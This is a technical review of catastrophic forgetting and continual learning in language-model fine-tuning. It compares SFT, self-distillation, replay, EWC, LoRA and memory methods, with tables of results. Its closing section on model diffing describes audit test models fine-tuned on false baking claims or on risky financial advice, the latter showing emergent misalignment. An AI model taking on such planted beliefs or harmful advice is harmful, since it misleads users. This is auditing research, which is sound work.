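RL needs a way to score answers, and many developers have only examples of good ones. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses such examples for on-policy training. In its method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), one model serves as both student and teacher. The teacher's prompt contains the question $x$, an expert's answer $c$ and a request that the teacher write its own response. The student's prompt contains only the question.

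The student writes an answer, and training moves its next-token probabilities toward the teacher's at each position in that answer:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, c)\big)$$

Suppose the student has written "The right tool is" and assigns 70% probability to a search tool and 30% to a weather tool. The teacher, which is given the expert's answer, assigns them 10% and 90%. Training makes the student more likely to name the weather tool after its own words, whereas SFT would train it to reproduce the expert's exact words.

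The formula has the student as $P$, but the researchers got better results with the teacher as $P$. The teacher's weights are usually a slow running average of the student's, so the teacher also improves during training.

SDFT works only if the model can learn from an example in its prompt. On the tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of problems without an example and 100% with one. Because the example contained the correct answer, the model could have been copying it, so the researchers read 50 responses from the teacher (the model with the example in its prompt) and found valid reasoning in all of them. The teacher's KL divergence from the base model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained with SFT. When the researchers trained models on three tasks in turn, the SDFT model retained the earlier tasks, while the SFT model lost much of each one as it learned the next.

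A theoretical analysis, *Learning without Overwriting* (2026), finds little difference between self-distillation and SFT in learning a single task, so the main reason to use SDFT is retention. But there are more cautious options than SDFT. *iSDFT* (2026) points out that SDFT treats the teacher as the complete target, which favors new learning over staying close to the current model.

### Learning rate and batch size

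*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) challenges the view that SFT causes forgetting because it is off-policy. The paper repeats the tool-use experiment with different learning rates and batch sizes (the number of examples that contribute to each update).

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Learning rate | Batch size | Tool use | Six older benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 41.24% | 64.97% |
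| SFT, aggressive | 0.00005 | 64 | 67.35% | 54.26% |
| SFT, gentle | 0.00001 | 16 | 66.32% | 63.54% |
| SDFT | 0.00001 | 64 | 67.35% | 64.39% |

The gentle SFT run scored 1.03 points lower on tool use but retained 9.27 points more of the older abilities. The tool-use test has 97 questions, so the gentle run gave one fewer correct answer on average.

In the aggressive run, the IFEval score fell from 73% to 40%, while MMLU fell by about 1 point. In the larger experiments, scores at the highest learning rate fell by 20 to 49 points on tests that require a written response, compared with 3 to 8 points on multiple-choice and similar tests. Some of the lost ability may therefore be suppressed rather than erased, but Joshi and colleagues did not run recovery tests.

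Both SFT runs made two passes through 4,046 examples. The gentle run took about 506 steps and the aggressive run about 126, so the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps was similar, at 0.0051 and 0.0063. If random movement grows with the square root of the number of steps, as in Luo and colleagues' account of forgetting, it would have been about 2.5 times as large in the aggressive run because of that run's higher learning rate. This could explain why the two runs learned similar amounts but forgot very different amounts. But the aggressive run's larger batches would have made each step less noisy, and Joshi and colleagues found no noticeable difference in the size of weight changes between runs that forgot catastrophically and runs that did not.

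When models were trained on chemistry and then tool use, reducing the learning rate and batch size in the second stage also helped, letting SFT retain chemistry and general abilities about as well as SDFT did.

### Two rules for selecting a model

Joshi and colleagues propose two ways to choose between training runs. Let $\Delta_L$ be the change in the new-task score and $\Delta_R$ the change in the average score on older abilities. The first rule chooses the run with the highest sum:

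$$U = \Delta_L + \Delta_R$$

The second chooses the largest gain among runs that stay within a forgetting limit $\epsilon$:

$$\max \Delta_L \quad \text{subject to} \quad -\Delta_R \le \epsilon$$

In the tool-use example, the aggressive SFT run gained 26.11 points and lost 10.71, so its sum is 15.40. The gentle run gained 25.08 and lost 1.43, for a sum of 23.65. The first rule therefore selects the gentle run.

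With a limit of 2 points, the second rule also selects the gentle run, because the aggressive one lost too much. With a limit of 11 points, it would select the aggressive run because that run got one more answer right. With a limit of 1 point, it would reject both SFT runs but accept SDFT, which lost 0.58 points.

Both rules use an average, which can hide a serious loss in one ability, so any ability that must not weaken needs its own limit.

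### SFT and self-distillation after tuning

For the full comparison, Joshi and colleagues used chemistry, tool use and legal questions from the US bar exam. They tried up to seven learning rates and three batch sizes, with three random seeds for each combination. For SDFT they also tried two speeds for updating the teacher. They measured retention in nine areas, including mathematics and safety. These are the results for the settings with the highest sum of gain and retention:

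| Qwen2.5 model and task | SFT gain | SFT loss | SDFT gain | SDFT loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| 7B, tool use | 28.5 | 2.8 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| 7B, law | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |
| 14B, chemistry | 26.5 | 1.3 | 29.8 | 3.1 |
| 14B, tool use | 7.6 | 1.6 | 6.9 | 2.0 |
| 14B, law | 19.9 | 5.3 | 24.6 | 3.0 |

SDFT learned more than SFT on chemistry but forgot more. The methods were nearly tied on tool use, although Joshi and colleagues selected and scored those models on the same 97 questions, which probably inflates the results. On law, SDFT learned more and forgot less at both model sizes. Legal training lowered the 7B model's mathematics score by 19 points with SFT and 2 points with SDFT.

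SDFT's advantage over SFT can depend on the forgetting limit. With a limit of 2 points on the legal task, the 7B model gained 7.3 points with SFT and 8.6 with SDFT. Raising the limit to 3 points left the SFT gain unchanged but increased the SDFT gain to 18.5.

SDFT retained old abilities over a wider range of learning rates than SFT, but it still needed tuning. On the legal task, choosing SDFT settings by new-task score alone increased the gain on the new task by 0.1 points and forgetting by 3.1 points. Choosing SFT settings the same way on the chemistry task increased the gain by 2.2 points and forgetting by 7.1 points.

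### Attention heads kept after RL

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, looked for an explanation inside the network. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with SFT, then trained the resulting model further with RL. For each version, they tried to identify the circuit of attention heads it used to answer chemistry questions.

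To find the circuit, they ran the model on a question and on an altered copy with a different correct answer. They then mixed each head's activations from the two runs:

$$\tilde a_h = (1-m_h)\,a_h^{\text{original}} + m_h\,a_h^{\text{altered}}$$

They trained the mask values $m_h$ to make the model give the altered question's answer while replacing as few heads as possible. The heads the mask selects form the circuit.

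The base model's circuit included 297 of the model's 576 heads. The SFT model's circuit kept about 52% of those heads, and the RL model's kept about 68%. In a comparison of strongly trained models, the overlap after the second pass through the data was 59.0% for SFT and 72.5% for RL. The RL model also retained more of its older abilities, even though its KL divergence from the base model was larger.

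Some of this overlap would be expected by chance. A random set of heads the size of the SFT circuit (about 265) would contain 46% of the base circuit on average, and one the size of the RL circuit (about 296) would contain 51%. The study doesn't report how well two searches of the unchanged base model agree, so some of the apparent change could come from the search itself.

Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured KL divergence on the older tasks instead of the new one, so their result also doesn't refute the KL account in *RL's Razor*. The RL model had already been through SFT, so the study doesn't compare RL directly with SFT, and RL may have restored some of the attention heads that SFT had displaced. The study covers only the attention heads of one model, and the circuits concern chemistry rather than the abilities that the model forgot.

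### How learning a style can damage correct answers

In *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) show how SFT could cause forgetting even if every training answer is correct. In their example, "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" are all correct answers to 2+2. SFT trains the model to prefer the teacher's wording, while RL rewards all three equally.

They studied a small linear classifier with two possible meanings, each of which it could express in several styles. The classifier chooses the answer with the highest score, so its decision depends on

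$$D(x) = \text{difference in meaning} + \text{difference between the strongest style preferences}$$

A positive $D$ selects the first meaning and a negative $D$ the second. Suppose the first meaning is correct and leads by 0.5. Training on another task adds 0.2 to the favorite style of the correct answer and 1.0 to the favorite style of the wrong one. Then $D = 0.5 + 0.2 - 1.0 = -0.3$, and the classifier gives the wrong answer although its preference between the meanings has not changed.

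In this model, SFT can cause forgetting of meanings because it learns style, while idealized RL does not change style and causes no forgetting. With limited training data, RL also made errors, but fewer than SFT at each learning rate. This comparison somewhat favors RL, because RL makes smaller updates to meaning at the same learning rate.

The gap disappeared in the idealized version when teachers used all styles equally or when the tasks' inputs were centered on zero. In theory, it also disappears if SFT continues long enough with small steps. The study did not test a language model, but developers could easily check whether one forgets less when its training answers are rewritten in its usual style.

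### Which disagreements tuning explains

Joshi and colleagues also reran some of Chen and colleagues' experiments on Llama models. Each cell shows the change on the new task, then the average change on the other tasks.

| Model and new task | SFT, original settings | SFT, gentler settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, MMLU | +9.3, −33.0 | +12.1, +0.6 | +12.0, −1.2 |
| 8B, IFEval | +22.6, −25.9 | +18.2, −1.6 | +21.4, −2.0 |
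| 1B, MMLU | +4.3, −24.0 | +6.2, −2.7 | +8.7, −0.1 |
| 1B, IFEval | +26.3, −20.8 | +24.6, −3.9 | +21.6, −0.3 |

The training settings explain most of the forgetting in all four cases. Gentler SFT retained old abilities about as well as GRPO at 8 billion weights, but GRPO still retained more at 1 billion weights. Joshi and colleagues did not tune GRPO in the same way, so it could do better than these results show.

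There is some doubt about which learning rate Chen and colleagues used for the 8B model. Their paper gives 0.000005, but the released training script uses 0.00005. Joshi and colleagues reran the training at the script's rate and reproduced the severe forgetting. At the lower rate, SFT on IFEval lost only 1.6 points, so the original runs probably used the script's rate.

Chen and colleagues tried a lower learning rate for SFT on the model's own answers. This reduced forgetting, but the model never reached the same new-task score, even after ten passes through the data. They compared only two rates, 0.0001 and 0.00001, so a rate in between might have worked.

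Tuning the learning rate and batch size doesn't resolve the disagreement between *RL's Razor* and Joshi and colleagues. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal tested SFT learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00009 and batch sizes from 16 to 128, a range that includes settings Joshi and colleagues found to cause little forgetting. They still found substantial forgetting at high chemistry scores in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights. Joshi and colleagues raised the 7B model's chemistry score by 34.6 points with only 1.4 points lost to forgetting. Differences in the example answers or in scoring might explain the conflicting results, but nobody has identified the cause.

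RL can also cause forgetting. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B with RL on the same mathematics problems. On many other tasks, one model improved while the other got worse. SFT on answers from a larger Qwen model caused broader forgetting, especially in Gemma, whose own answers were probably less like the larger model's. But the SFT learning rate was 50 times the RL rate, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference would remain if the learning rates were tuned.

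### A procedure for choosing settings

1. Before training, set the smallest useful gain on the new task, the largest acceptable average loss, and separate limits for critical abilities. The tests must be large enough to detect losses of that size.

2. Start with SFT, a batch size of 16 and two passes through the data. For a 7B model, Joshi and colleagues searched learning rates from 0.000005 to 0.0001. Begin near the middle of the list. If the average loss exceeds 2 points, try the middle of the lower half, and otherwise the middle of the upper half. Continue until no rates remain.

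3. Among the runs that meet every limit, choose the one with the highest sum of gain and retention. Try the next larger batch size at the same rate, and continue only if the sum improves. When Joshi and colleagues applied their version of this search to their 7B results, it needed four settings instead of 21. It found the best setting for chemistry and tool use but fell 2.72 points short on law, where the best setting exceeded the 2-point loss that steers the search.

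4. Use a few varied tests during the search and the full set for the finalists. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments, one general-knowledge test, one mathematics test and one safety test led to the same choices as all nine areas. They selected these three using the chemistry results, and the choice also worked for tool use and law. An ability outside their set, such as Spanish, still needs its own test.

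5. If no SFT run gives enough gain within the limits, try SDFT, which takes about 1.9 times as much computation to train. If a program can score the answers, SFT on fresh correct answers from the model or full RL are also options. Replay of old data and penalties on weight changes can be added to any of these methods.

6. Compare KL divergence on the new task across runs. An unusually high value is a reason to run the full retention tests early, but a low value is not a reason to skip them.

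7. Repeat the chosen run with different random seeds, then test it on questions that played no part in the selection.

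## Protecting earlier skills across many rounds of fine-tuning

Small losses can add up over repeated rounds of fine-tuning. A model that loses 2 points on a test in each of ten rounds ends up 20 points lower. To reduce these losses, developers can train on old data again, limit which weights change or how far, or keep new knowledge outside the shared weights. Each method can also limit how much the model learns.

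### Replay

Replay mixes examples from earlier training into each new round, so that training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\beta)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}$$

where $\beta$ is the share of old data in the mix. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment with invented people, replay preserved far more of the old facts than any method that used no old data.

Repeating old data mainly adds training time, since text takes up little disk space. Suppose each of ten rounds brings one unit of new data. A developer who repeats all the earlier data every round trains on 55 units in total, compared with 10 if no data is repeated. If old data instead makes up 20% of the mix each round, the total is at most 12.5 units, but by the tenth round nine earlier tasks share that 20%, or about 2% each.

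In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) argue that replay also gets harder to manage with each stage of training, because the stored examples have to cover all of them. Some developers can't keep the data, such as the hospital in the earlier example, which may have to delete its discharge letters.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the method that Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed in 2016, needs the old data only once. At the end of a round, the developer saves each weight's value $\theta_i^*$ and estimates its importance $F_i$, usually with the diagonal Fisher information defined earlier. The next round minimizes

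$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty estimates how much the old task's loss will rise. The estimate holds only for small moves and ignores interactions between weights.

Suppose two weights start at 0 and the new task needs them to add up to 1, with a loss of $\frac{1}{2}(\theta_1 + \theta_2 - 1)^2$. The first weight has importance 1 and the second has importance 1/8. With $\lambda = 1$, the results are:

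| | First weight | Second weight | Sum | Estimated rise in old loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.141 |
| EWC | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.045 |

EWC mostly changes the less important weight. This cuts the estimated damage by two-thirds but leaves the new task slightly short of its target. If both weights had importance 1, each would stop at 0.33, and the sum would reach only 0.67. EWC therefore works best when the new task can use weights that matter little to the old one.

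For a model with 7 billion weights, the saved weights and the importance values take about 14 GB each in bf16. Someone who downloads a model without its training data also has to estimate importance from substitute text, which may miss some abilities.

### Low-rank adapters

In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, Pandey (2026) trained BERT-base, a small language model from 2018, on four tasks in turn: judging whether one sentence follows from another, recognizing paraphrases, judging grammar, and classifying sentiment. Pandey compared full fine-tuning with rank-8 LoRA, using five runs of each, and tested EWC separately with different random seeds.

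The first two columns below are his results. The third, average accuracy just after learning each task, can be calculated from them. It equals the final average accuracy plus three-quarters of the average forgetting, because the last task has no time to be forgotten.

| Method | Average forgetting | Final average accuracy | Implied accuracy just after learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 19.9 points | 64.5% | 79% |
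| LoRA | 0.6 points | 59.5% | 60% |
| EWC, strongest setting | 15.5 points | 67.0% | 79% |

LoRA forgot almost nothing, but it learned far less. Always giving the most common answer would average about 60% on these four tests, so the LoRA models may have had almost nothing to forget. A likely cause is the learning rate, which Pandey set to 0.00002 for both methods, while Lin and colleagues tried LoRA at rates up to ten times as high. EWC forgot much more than LoRA but still finished with the best accuracy.

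Biderman and colleagues had already described this trade-off in the title of a 2024 paper, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. The trade-off is still a reason for caution, although Pandey's comparison probably exaggerates it.

Pandey also froze different shares of the model's weights and found that forgetting dropped sharply once more than about 95% were frozen. He concludes that LoRA helps mainly because it leaves the original weights unchanged, and that the low rank of its updates matters less. That is plausible, but forgetting would also drop if the model could barely learn with so few trainable weights.

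With LoRA, a developer also has to decide whether to keep training the same adapter in each round or merge it into the model and start a new one. Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, compared the two by teaching a Qwen model with 125 billion backbone weights to inflect words in seven languages, one after another. The loss on earlier languages rose by an average of 0.30 with a single adapter and 0.16 with merging. Continuing to train one adapter overwrites the two thin matrices that hold the earlier languages. Merging prevents later rounds from changing what those matrices learned directly. The comparison was a single run, and merged adapters can leave intruder dimensions that build up over many rounds.

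A third option is to keep a separate adapter for each task and load only the one needed. This prevents forgetting, but storage grows with every task, the system must identify the current task, and nothing learned in one round helps with the next.

### Training only some modules

Pandey's 95% threshold does not always hold. Zhu, Gong and colleagues at the University of Illinois found in *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?* (2025) that models can retain their abilities even when training changes a large share of the weights, as long as it leaves certain matrices unchanged.

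They taught LLaVA-OneVision, a model that answers questions about images, five skills in turn: identifying birds, counting objects, answering questions about medical images, reading text and reading clocks. They also tracked its scores on eight general benchmarks. The table shows changes in percentage points, averaged over three task orders.

| Weights trained | Each new skill, just after learning | The five skills at the end | General benchmarks at the end |
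|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | +29.9 | +9.2 | −27.4 |
| Whole language model | +31.8 | +13.0 | −23.3 |
| All MLP matrices | +31.1 | +15.5 | −15.7 |
| MLP gate and expanding matrices | +30.5 | +27.1 | −2.1 |
| All attention matrices | +24.9 | +23.1 | −0.6 |
| Query, key and value matrices | +14.9 | +14.5 | +0.2 |

Freezing only the MLP matrix that shrinks the vector back to its original size prevented most of the forgetting and reduced learning by 0.6 points. The gate and expanding matrices, which were not frozen, make up two-thirds of the MLP weights, far more than 5% of the model.

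Zhu and colleagues think the frozen matrix matters because it writes the MLP's result into the running sum, where it can push the model toward certain output tokens. To test this, they trained models to count and then asked them for ordinary image captions. Full MLP training made number words much more likely, and one model produced the caption "There are 2 photos in the photo". Across methods and training steps, the probability of number words had a rank correlation of 0.84 with forgetting. Training on a different skill afterward restored some of the lost performance. Much of what seemed forgotten was therefore probably suppressed rather than erased, which may explain why such a simple restriction worked so well.

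The results were more mixed on other models. On LLaVA-NeXT, both selective methods still lost about 8 or 9 points on the general benchmarks, compared with 36 for training the whole language model. On Qwen2.5-VL, attention-only training lost nothing, while training the gate and expanding matrices lost 4.6 points.

Selective training needs no old data or extra storage, and it can be faster than LoRA. Attention-only training processed 1.46 examples per second on four H100 chips, compared with 1.27 for LoRA.

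Zhu and colleagues also tested Learning without Forgetting, which adds a KL penalty when the model's outputs on the new data differ from those of the previous checkpoint. It reliably reduced forgetting, though the model sometimes learned the new skill less well. It needs a copy of the previous checkpoint and extra computation to run it, but no old data.

Wang, Ping and colleagues (2026), in *LoKI*, choose which weights to train more finely, using research on where transformers store knowledge. In two practical fine-tuning scenarios, they report better retention of general abilities than with other parameter-efficient methods, and new-task performance close to or above that of full fine-tuning. Freezing the lower layers, described earlier, is a cruder version of the same idea.

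### Averaging checkpoints and combining answers

Averaging keeps only part of each weight update:

$$\theta = \theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{new}} - \theta_{\text{old}})$$

Averaging needs two checkpoints and no further training, so a developer can try several values of $\alpha$ with little compute. Zhu and colleagues found that averaging could preserve general abilities well, but that the best $\alpha$ depended on the task. Harmon and colleagues' failed attempts, described earlier, are another reason to test the averaged model.

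Over many rounds, the effect of weight averaging depends on which old checkpoint the developer uses. With $\alpha = 0.5$, averaging with the previous round's checkpoint keeps each update at half strength. Averaging with the original base model also halves all the earlier updates each round, so after five rounds only 1/32 of the first update remains, unless later training restores it.

Another option is to keep both models and use them together. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026), the fine-tuned model answers first, and its parent then writes the final answer with that response in its prompt. Over eight pairs of models fine-tuned for mathematics, the parents averaged 11.3% on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, while the fine-tuned models averaged 56.0% and the combination 53.8%. On IFEval, which tests instruction-following,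 the averages were 71.3%, 52.7% and 69.8%, respectively.

This method works on finished models and needs no access to their weights, but every question requires running two models in sequence. Each additional specialist is another model to store, and the system has to choose which one to use.

### Sparse memory layers

Lin and colleagues replaced one MLP in a 1.3-billion-weight model with a memory of a million small, separately trainable slots, and pretrained the model with the memory in place. For each token, each of the memory layer's four heads selects the 32 slots whose keys best match the current vector and adds up the slots' values, weighted by how well their keys match.

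Training every slot that a new fact uses still caused forgetting, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. Lin and colleagues therefore train only the slots that the new batch uses unusually often. They score slot $i$ as

$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \ln \frac{|B|+1}{b(i)+1}$$

where $c(i)$ is how often the new batch uses the slot, $|B|$ is the number of background batches, here 1,000 batches of general web text, and $b(i)$ is how many of those use the slot. Suppose one slot receives 4% of the new batch's lookups and appears in 900 background batches. It scores 0.004. Another receives 2% but appears in only 9 background batches, and it scores 0.092. The second slot gets trained first, although the new batch uses it half as often.

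The models then learned 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, with sparse memory training limited to 500 trainable slots per step. Scores on a separate set of questions, NaturalQuestions, fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory training. Sparse memory training used a different optimizer, SGD, from the other two methods. When full fine-tuning and LoRA also used SGD, they forgot less but learned less. Sparse memory training still gave the best trade-off between learning and forgetting across a range of settings, which makes the result more convincing. Lin and colleagues did not compare it with replay.

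Most existing models have no memory layers. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds them to pretrained models and again reports much less forgetting than with full fine-tuning.

Protecting the base model's abilities doesn't necessarily protect skills learned in earlier rounds. The model in Wu's experiment has a built-in table indexed by pairs and triples of tokens. Wu compared the two LoRA methods with a third approach, training only the relevant rows of this table.

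| Method | Change in representations of mathematics | Change in representations of code | Rise in loss on earlier languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table rows | 26% | 15% | 0.31 |
| One continued adapter | 97% | 39% | 0.30 |
| Fresh adapter merged each round | 64% | 35% | 0.16 |

With table training, the change in the mathematics representations reached 25% after the first language and then stayed about level. But the languages shared rows, so later ones interfered with earlier ones as much as in the continued adapter. The table also learned difficult languages less well. Larger changes to the mathematics representations did no visible harm, since both LoRA methods slightly lowered the loss on worked solutions. The model forgot a language more when the representations of that language's own test questions changed more. General benchmarks alone can therefore miss the loss of skills from earlier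 rounds.

### Sequential training in robotics

These protections are sometimes unnecessary. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) used RL and LoRA to train robot-control models on one task after another. The models receive a camera image and a written instruction and output movements. The table shows their results, averaged over three sets of five simulated tasks.

| Method | Final success on trained tasks | Forgetting | Change on untrained tasks |
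|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.2% | – | – |
| Plain sequential training | 88.1% | −0.4 points | +4.9 points |
| Separate adapters | 86.8% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Replay of expert demonstrations | 85.9% | 1.6 | +1.6 |
| Replay matching the old model's outputs | 83.4% | 2.1 | +3.4 |
| EWC | 78.4% | 0.5 | +3.3 |
| Averaging at half strength | 76.3% | 1.8 | +2.9 |
| All tasks at once | 90.7% | – | +3.2 |

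The models hardly forgot anything under plain training, so the added protections had little to prevent. EWC and averaging mainly made them learn less. Forgetting also stayed low in a sequence of 30 tasks.

Hu and colleagues then removed one ingredient at a time on one set of tasks:

| Setup | Final success | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Large pretrained model, RL and LoRA | 81.2% | 0.3 points |
| SFT instead of RL | 29.9% | 78.7 |
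| Network with 12 million weights | 13.1% | 11.4 |
| No LoRA | 7.3% | 40.9 |

The small network's forgetting score looks mild only because the network had little success left to lose. Based on its figures, its success rate just after learning each of the first four tasks averaged at most 28%, although it had started at 67%.

The results suggest that all three ingredients matter, but the evidence for LoRA is weaker than it looks. Hu and colleagues kept LoRA's learning rate when they trained all the weights. The resulting update was about nine times as large as LoRA's, measured by the sum of its singular values, so a lower rate might have prevented much of the forgetting. With a rank-512 adapter, forgetting was only 0.6 points, which is further evidence that a very low rank is not essential. The tasks in this set are also very similar, since in all five the robot picks up a black bowl and puts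 it on a plate.

Developers fine-tuning a language model over many rounds should first try plain sequential training with well-chosen settings, and add protection against forgetting only if tests show a loss of earlier skills.

### Loss of plasticity

A model that forgets nothing may still gradually become worse at learning. This loss of plasticity persists even when every weight is free to change, unlike the limits that EWC or freezing impose.

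Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, tested for it in transformers with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting embeddings. The models trained on eight languages in a repeating cycle, with 5 billion tokens of each. After every cycle, the researchers trained a copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, measured how quickly its loss fell, and discarded the copy. With $A_k$ as the area under the loss curve after cycle $k$, they report

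$$100\left(\frac{A_k}{A_1} - 1\right)$$

A value of +1 means the loss during the Vietnamese training averaged 1% higher than after the first cycle. This kind of test is better than comparing scores on successive tasks, which may differ in difficulty.

Larger models at first got better at learning Vietnamese, but all of them eventually started to get worse. The turning point came later in larger models, after roughly

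$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \cdot P^{0.83}$$

blocks of 5 billion tokens, where $P$ is the number of weights outside the embeddings. Doubling the size of a model therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. Three smaller models also lost plasticity when they trained on a constant mixture of the languages, so abrupt changes of task are not the only cause.

The formula predicts a turning point at 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion weights and at about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues compare this with *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), which found worse results after fine-tuning in 1-billion-weight models pretrained on more than 2 trillion tokens, but no consistent effect in 7-billion-weight models at 2 trillion. The agreement is encouraging, but a 7-billion-weight model is 22 times the size of the largest model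 used to derive the formula. Worse results after fine-tuning can also come from greater forgetting, not slower learning.

Large pretrained models may therefore lose some plasticity, but mostly during pretraining. A typical fine-tune uses far fewer than 5 billion tokens, so by this formula even dozens of rounds would add little to that loss. No one has shown that the formula holds for narrow fine-tuning data or RL.

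Continual backpropagation, which Dohare and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, is meant to restore plasticity by periodically resetting the network's least active units so they can learn something new. Inactive units accumulated in some of Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' models, reaching more than 95% of one layer. But their 12-million-weight model kept losing plasticity without any increase in inactive units, so resetting them is unlikely to fully restore plasticity.

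Resetting too much of a model destroys useful knowledge. In *FIRE* (2026), a full reset performed poorly when a small GPT model continued pretraining, while a more limited reinitialization restored some plasticity and lost less knowledge.

### Changing weights or using external memory

The alternative is to leave the weights alone and keep new information in documents, notes or past conversations that the system adds to the prompt when needed. Stored text can't overwrite the model's skills. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that people can inspect such a memory and undo changes to it, although each query takes more compute. External memory can also return a passage word for word, which *How LoRA Remembers?* (2026) describes as difficult when the knowledge is stored in weights.

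Storing information does not ensure that a model uses it well. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, gave AI systems long series of related problems, such as questions about an unfamiliar database. They ran each system with and without its earlier experience and measured

$$\text{gain} = \frac{r_{\text{with}} - r_{\text{without}}}{r_{\max} - r_{\text{without}}}$$

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 25%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best result, a gain of 25.4%, when the whole history was kept in its prompt. The same model gained 18.2% when it used a notepad that it edited itself. ACE, a system that maintains a list of lessons, gained 8.6% and cost the most to run.

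Systems also tended to keep early mistakes, even when feedback contradicted them. External memory can therefore have its own stability–plasticity dilemma, in which old notes interfere with new information.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests agents on 120 professional tasks, each with five levels that build on one another. The agents had fixed weights but could keep notes and skills between tasks. The best, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and completed all five in 23.3% of tasks. These scores depend partly on how capable the model was to begin with, and newer models may do better.

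Neither benchmark compares these agents with models that update their weights. *Always-On Agents* cites a 2025 benchmark in which external memory did better than weight updates and forgetting grew as interactions got longer. Lin and colleagues, however, accept that retrieval suits facts but doubt that it suits skills such as reasoning or coding, where it's harder to know which past experience to look up. *Panini* (2026) recommends using both retrieval and weight updates. For the hospital, that could mean training the model to write discharge letters and having it look up current drug guidelines.

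### Matching methods to constraints

| Constraint | Method to try | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Old data is available | Replay, with examples of every skill that matters | More training, and no direct protection for skills the examples leave out |
| No old data, but the previous checkpoint is available | A KL penalty toward that checkpoint's outputs | Extra computation, and sometimes less learning |
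| No old data and little storage | Train only the attention matrices, or only the MLP gate and expanding matrices | Results vary between models |
| Old data is available now but must be deleted | EWC, with importance measured before deletion | Two extra numbers per weight, and less learning if the penalty is too strong |
| A program can score the answers | Sequential RL with LoRA | Best evidence comes from similar robot tasks |
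| An earlier skill must not change at all | A separate adapter for each task | The system must choose the right adapter |
| The fine-tuned model is finished and retraining is impossible | Give its answer to the parent model, or average the two checkpoints | Two models per query, or a weaker new skill |
| The model has memory layers | Train only the slots specific to the new data | Later rounds can overwrite earlier ones |
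| Facts change often or must be removable | External memory | Longer prompts, and retrieval that can miss or misuse information |
| Further training will run to trillions of tokens | Test regularly how fast a copy learns an unfamiliar task | No proven cure if learning slows |

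## Finding out what an unknown fine-tune changed

An auditor often has a base model and a modified version of it, but not the data used to modify it. Retention tests cover only the abilities that someone thought to test. Model diffing compares the two models directly to find changes that nobody was looking for. It assumes that the base model is the parent, which the auditor should confirm with a descent test.

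Several studies use the same test model, which researchers fine-tuned on synthetic documents full of false claims about baking, such as that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F and use frozen butter. An auditor who has never seen the documents would want to find their subject, then the specific claims.

| Method | Access needed | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers | Chat access to both models | Collecting answers to about 1,000 prompts for another model to compare |
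| Diff Mining | Scores for every possible next token | Running both models on the openings of 1,000 texts |
| Watch the Weights | Both weight files | Splitting two weight updates per layer into directions, then running sample prompts |
| Activation Difference Lens | Internal activations | Running both models on the openings of 10,000 texts, then questioning them |
| Delta-Crosscoder | Internal activations | Training a new network on about 200 million tokens |

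### Comparing written answers

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested a method that needs only chat access. They gave both models the same prompts from real chatbot users. Another language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, a program grouped similar differences, and the language model turned each group into a hypothesis, such as "the fine-tuned model gives shorter answers". A judge model then checked each hypothesis on 500 new prompts:

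$$\text{frequency} = \frac{\text{right} + \text{wrong}}{n}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{right}}{\text{right} + \text{wrong}}$$

Here "right" is the number of prompts on which the predicted model showed the behavior more strongly, and "wrong" is the number on which the other model did.

One test model had been trained to give risky financial advice, which can also make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects (emergent misalignment). The hypothesis that it gave harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4% (17 of the 500 prompts). The comparison also showed that its answers averaged 68 tokens, while the original model's averaged 496.

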